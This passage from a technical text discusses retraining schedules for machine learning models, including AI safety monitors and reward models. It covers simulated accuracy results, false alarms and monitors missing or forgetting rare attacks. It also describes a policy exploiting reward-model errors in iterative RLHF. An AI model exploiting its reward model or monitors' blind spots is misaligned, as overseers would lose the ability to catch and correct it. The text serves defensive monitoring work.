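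*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of errors and the model's future accuracy. Suppose each retraining costs c, and the weekly cost of errors then rises by s every week until the next one. The average weekly cost of retraining every T weeks is c/T + sT/2, which is lowest at T = √(2c/s). With invented values of $5,000 for c and $200 for s, the best interval is about seven weeks. If s is four times as large, the best interval halves. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that drift matters only where it affects the questions people ask. For example, if the prices of studio flats change but everyone asks about mansions, retraining isn't worth the cost.

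Instead of following a schedule, developers can wait for a sign of trouble. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, using a linear classifier and a limited number of retrainings. The table shows accuracy after the drift began, when the model stayed fixed between retrainings:

| Retraining | Synthetic data | Network intrusions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
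| On a fixed schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| When the error rate passes a limit | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| When a drift test raises an alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

The error limit did badly because it used up most of its retrainings before the drift began. On the synthetic data, the normal error rate was 23.8% and the limit was 27%, measured over the last 200 examples. That measurement has a standard error of about 3 points, so the measured rate would exceed the limit by chance about one time in seven. The result is evidence against setting a limit this close to the normal error rate, and the sequential tests described earlier are designed to avoid such false alarms. The drift test Dasari used often missed gradual change.

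Other results favour triggers. On synthetic data where the old and new rules kept alternating, the error limit did slightly better than the schedule, though the difference could be due to chance. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports a simulation in which retraining in response to errors balanced accuracy and cost clearly better than retraining at regular intervals. It seems sensible to combine the two by retraining on a slow fixed schedule, and earlier when a reliable test raises an alarm.

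When Dasari updated the model after every example, the schedule for full retraining made almost no difference, and every schedule finished within about 1.5 points of never retraining in full. But the labels arrived immediately, which is rare for monitors and reward models. Delay can also cause a system to miss scheduled retrainings. When retraining and deployment took 520 steps and the schedule called for a retraining every 500, the system skipped every other one.

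### The case against frequent retraining

A developer who retrains often can replace a good model with a worse one by chance. Suppose the new model is truly 1 point worse, and the developer compares the two on 400 recent cases. If the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, the worse model will look better about 30% of the time. Requiring a clear lead before switching makes this mistake less likely but delays real improvements.

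The system also affects the data it is retrained on. If reviewers label only the prompts that a monitor flags, the new training data leave out every attack it missed. Suppose 100 attacks arrive in English and 100 in German, and the monitor catches 90 of the English attacks and 20 of the German ones. German then makes up 18% of the attacks in the new training data instead of 50%. Random audits, weighted as described earlier, correct for this.

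*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a similar loop for reward models. The policy's answers earn a reward now and determine what the next reward model learns, but standard training ignores the later effect. The policy can therefore exploit an error in the reward model and produce training data that reinforce the error. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true reward. This is an argument against shrinking a reward model that the developer will retrain often. The paper's remedy penalises the policy for steering the next reward model. Whatever the retraining schedule, the developer should follow Liu and colleagues' advice to judge the policy by independent tests as well as by the reward model that trained it.

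A short training window can also make a monitor forget rare threats. If a team labels 2,000 prompts a week and keeps eight weeks of them, an attack that accounts for one label in 20,000 has a 45% chance of being absent from the training data. Dasari saw a mild form of forgetting in the loan data. Among models that also learned from every example, those retrained on a schedule reached 70.2%, compared with 71.5% for those never retrained. Dasari attributes the difference to retraining on a small set of recent examples.

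The developer can keep a permanent collection of old attacks, give it a fixed share of the weight in every retraining, and hold some old attacks out of training to test each new monitor. If adding the old attacks makes the monitor's head worse at catching new ones, even with plenty of labels for both, the head may be too restricted to learn both, and a larger one is worth testing.
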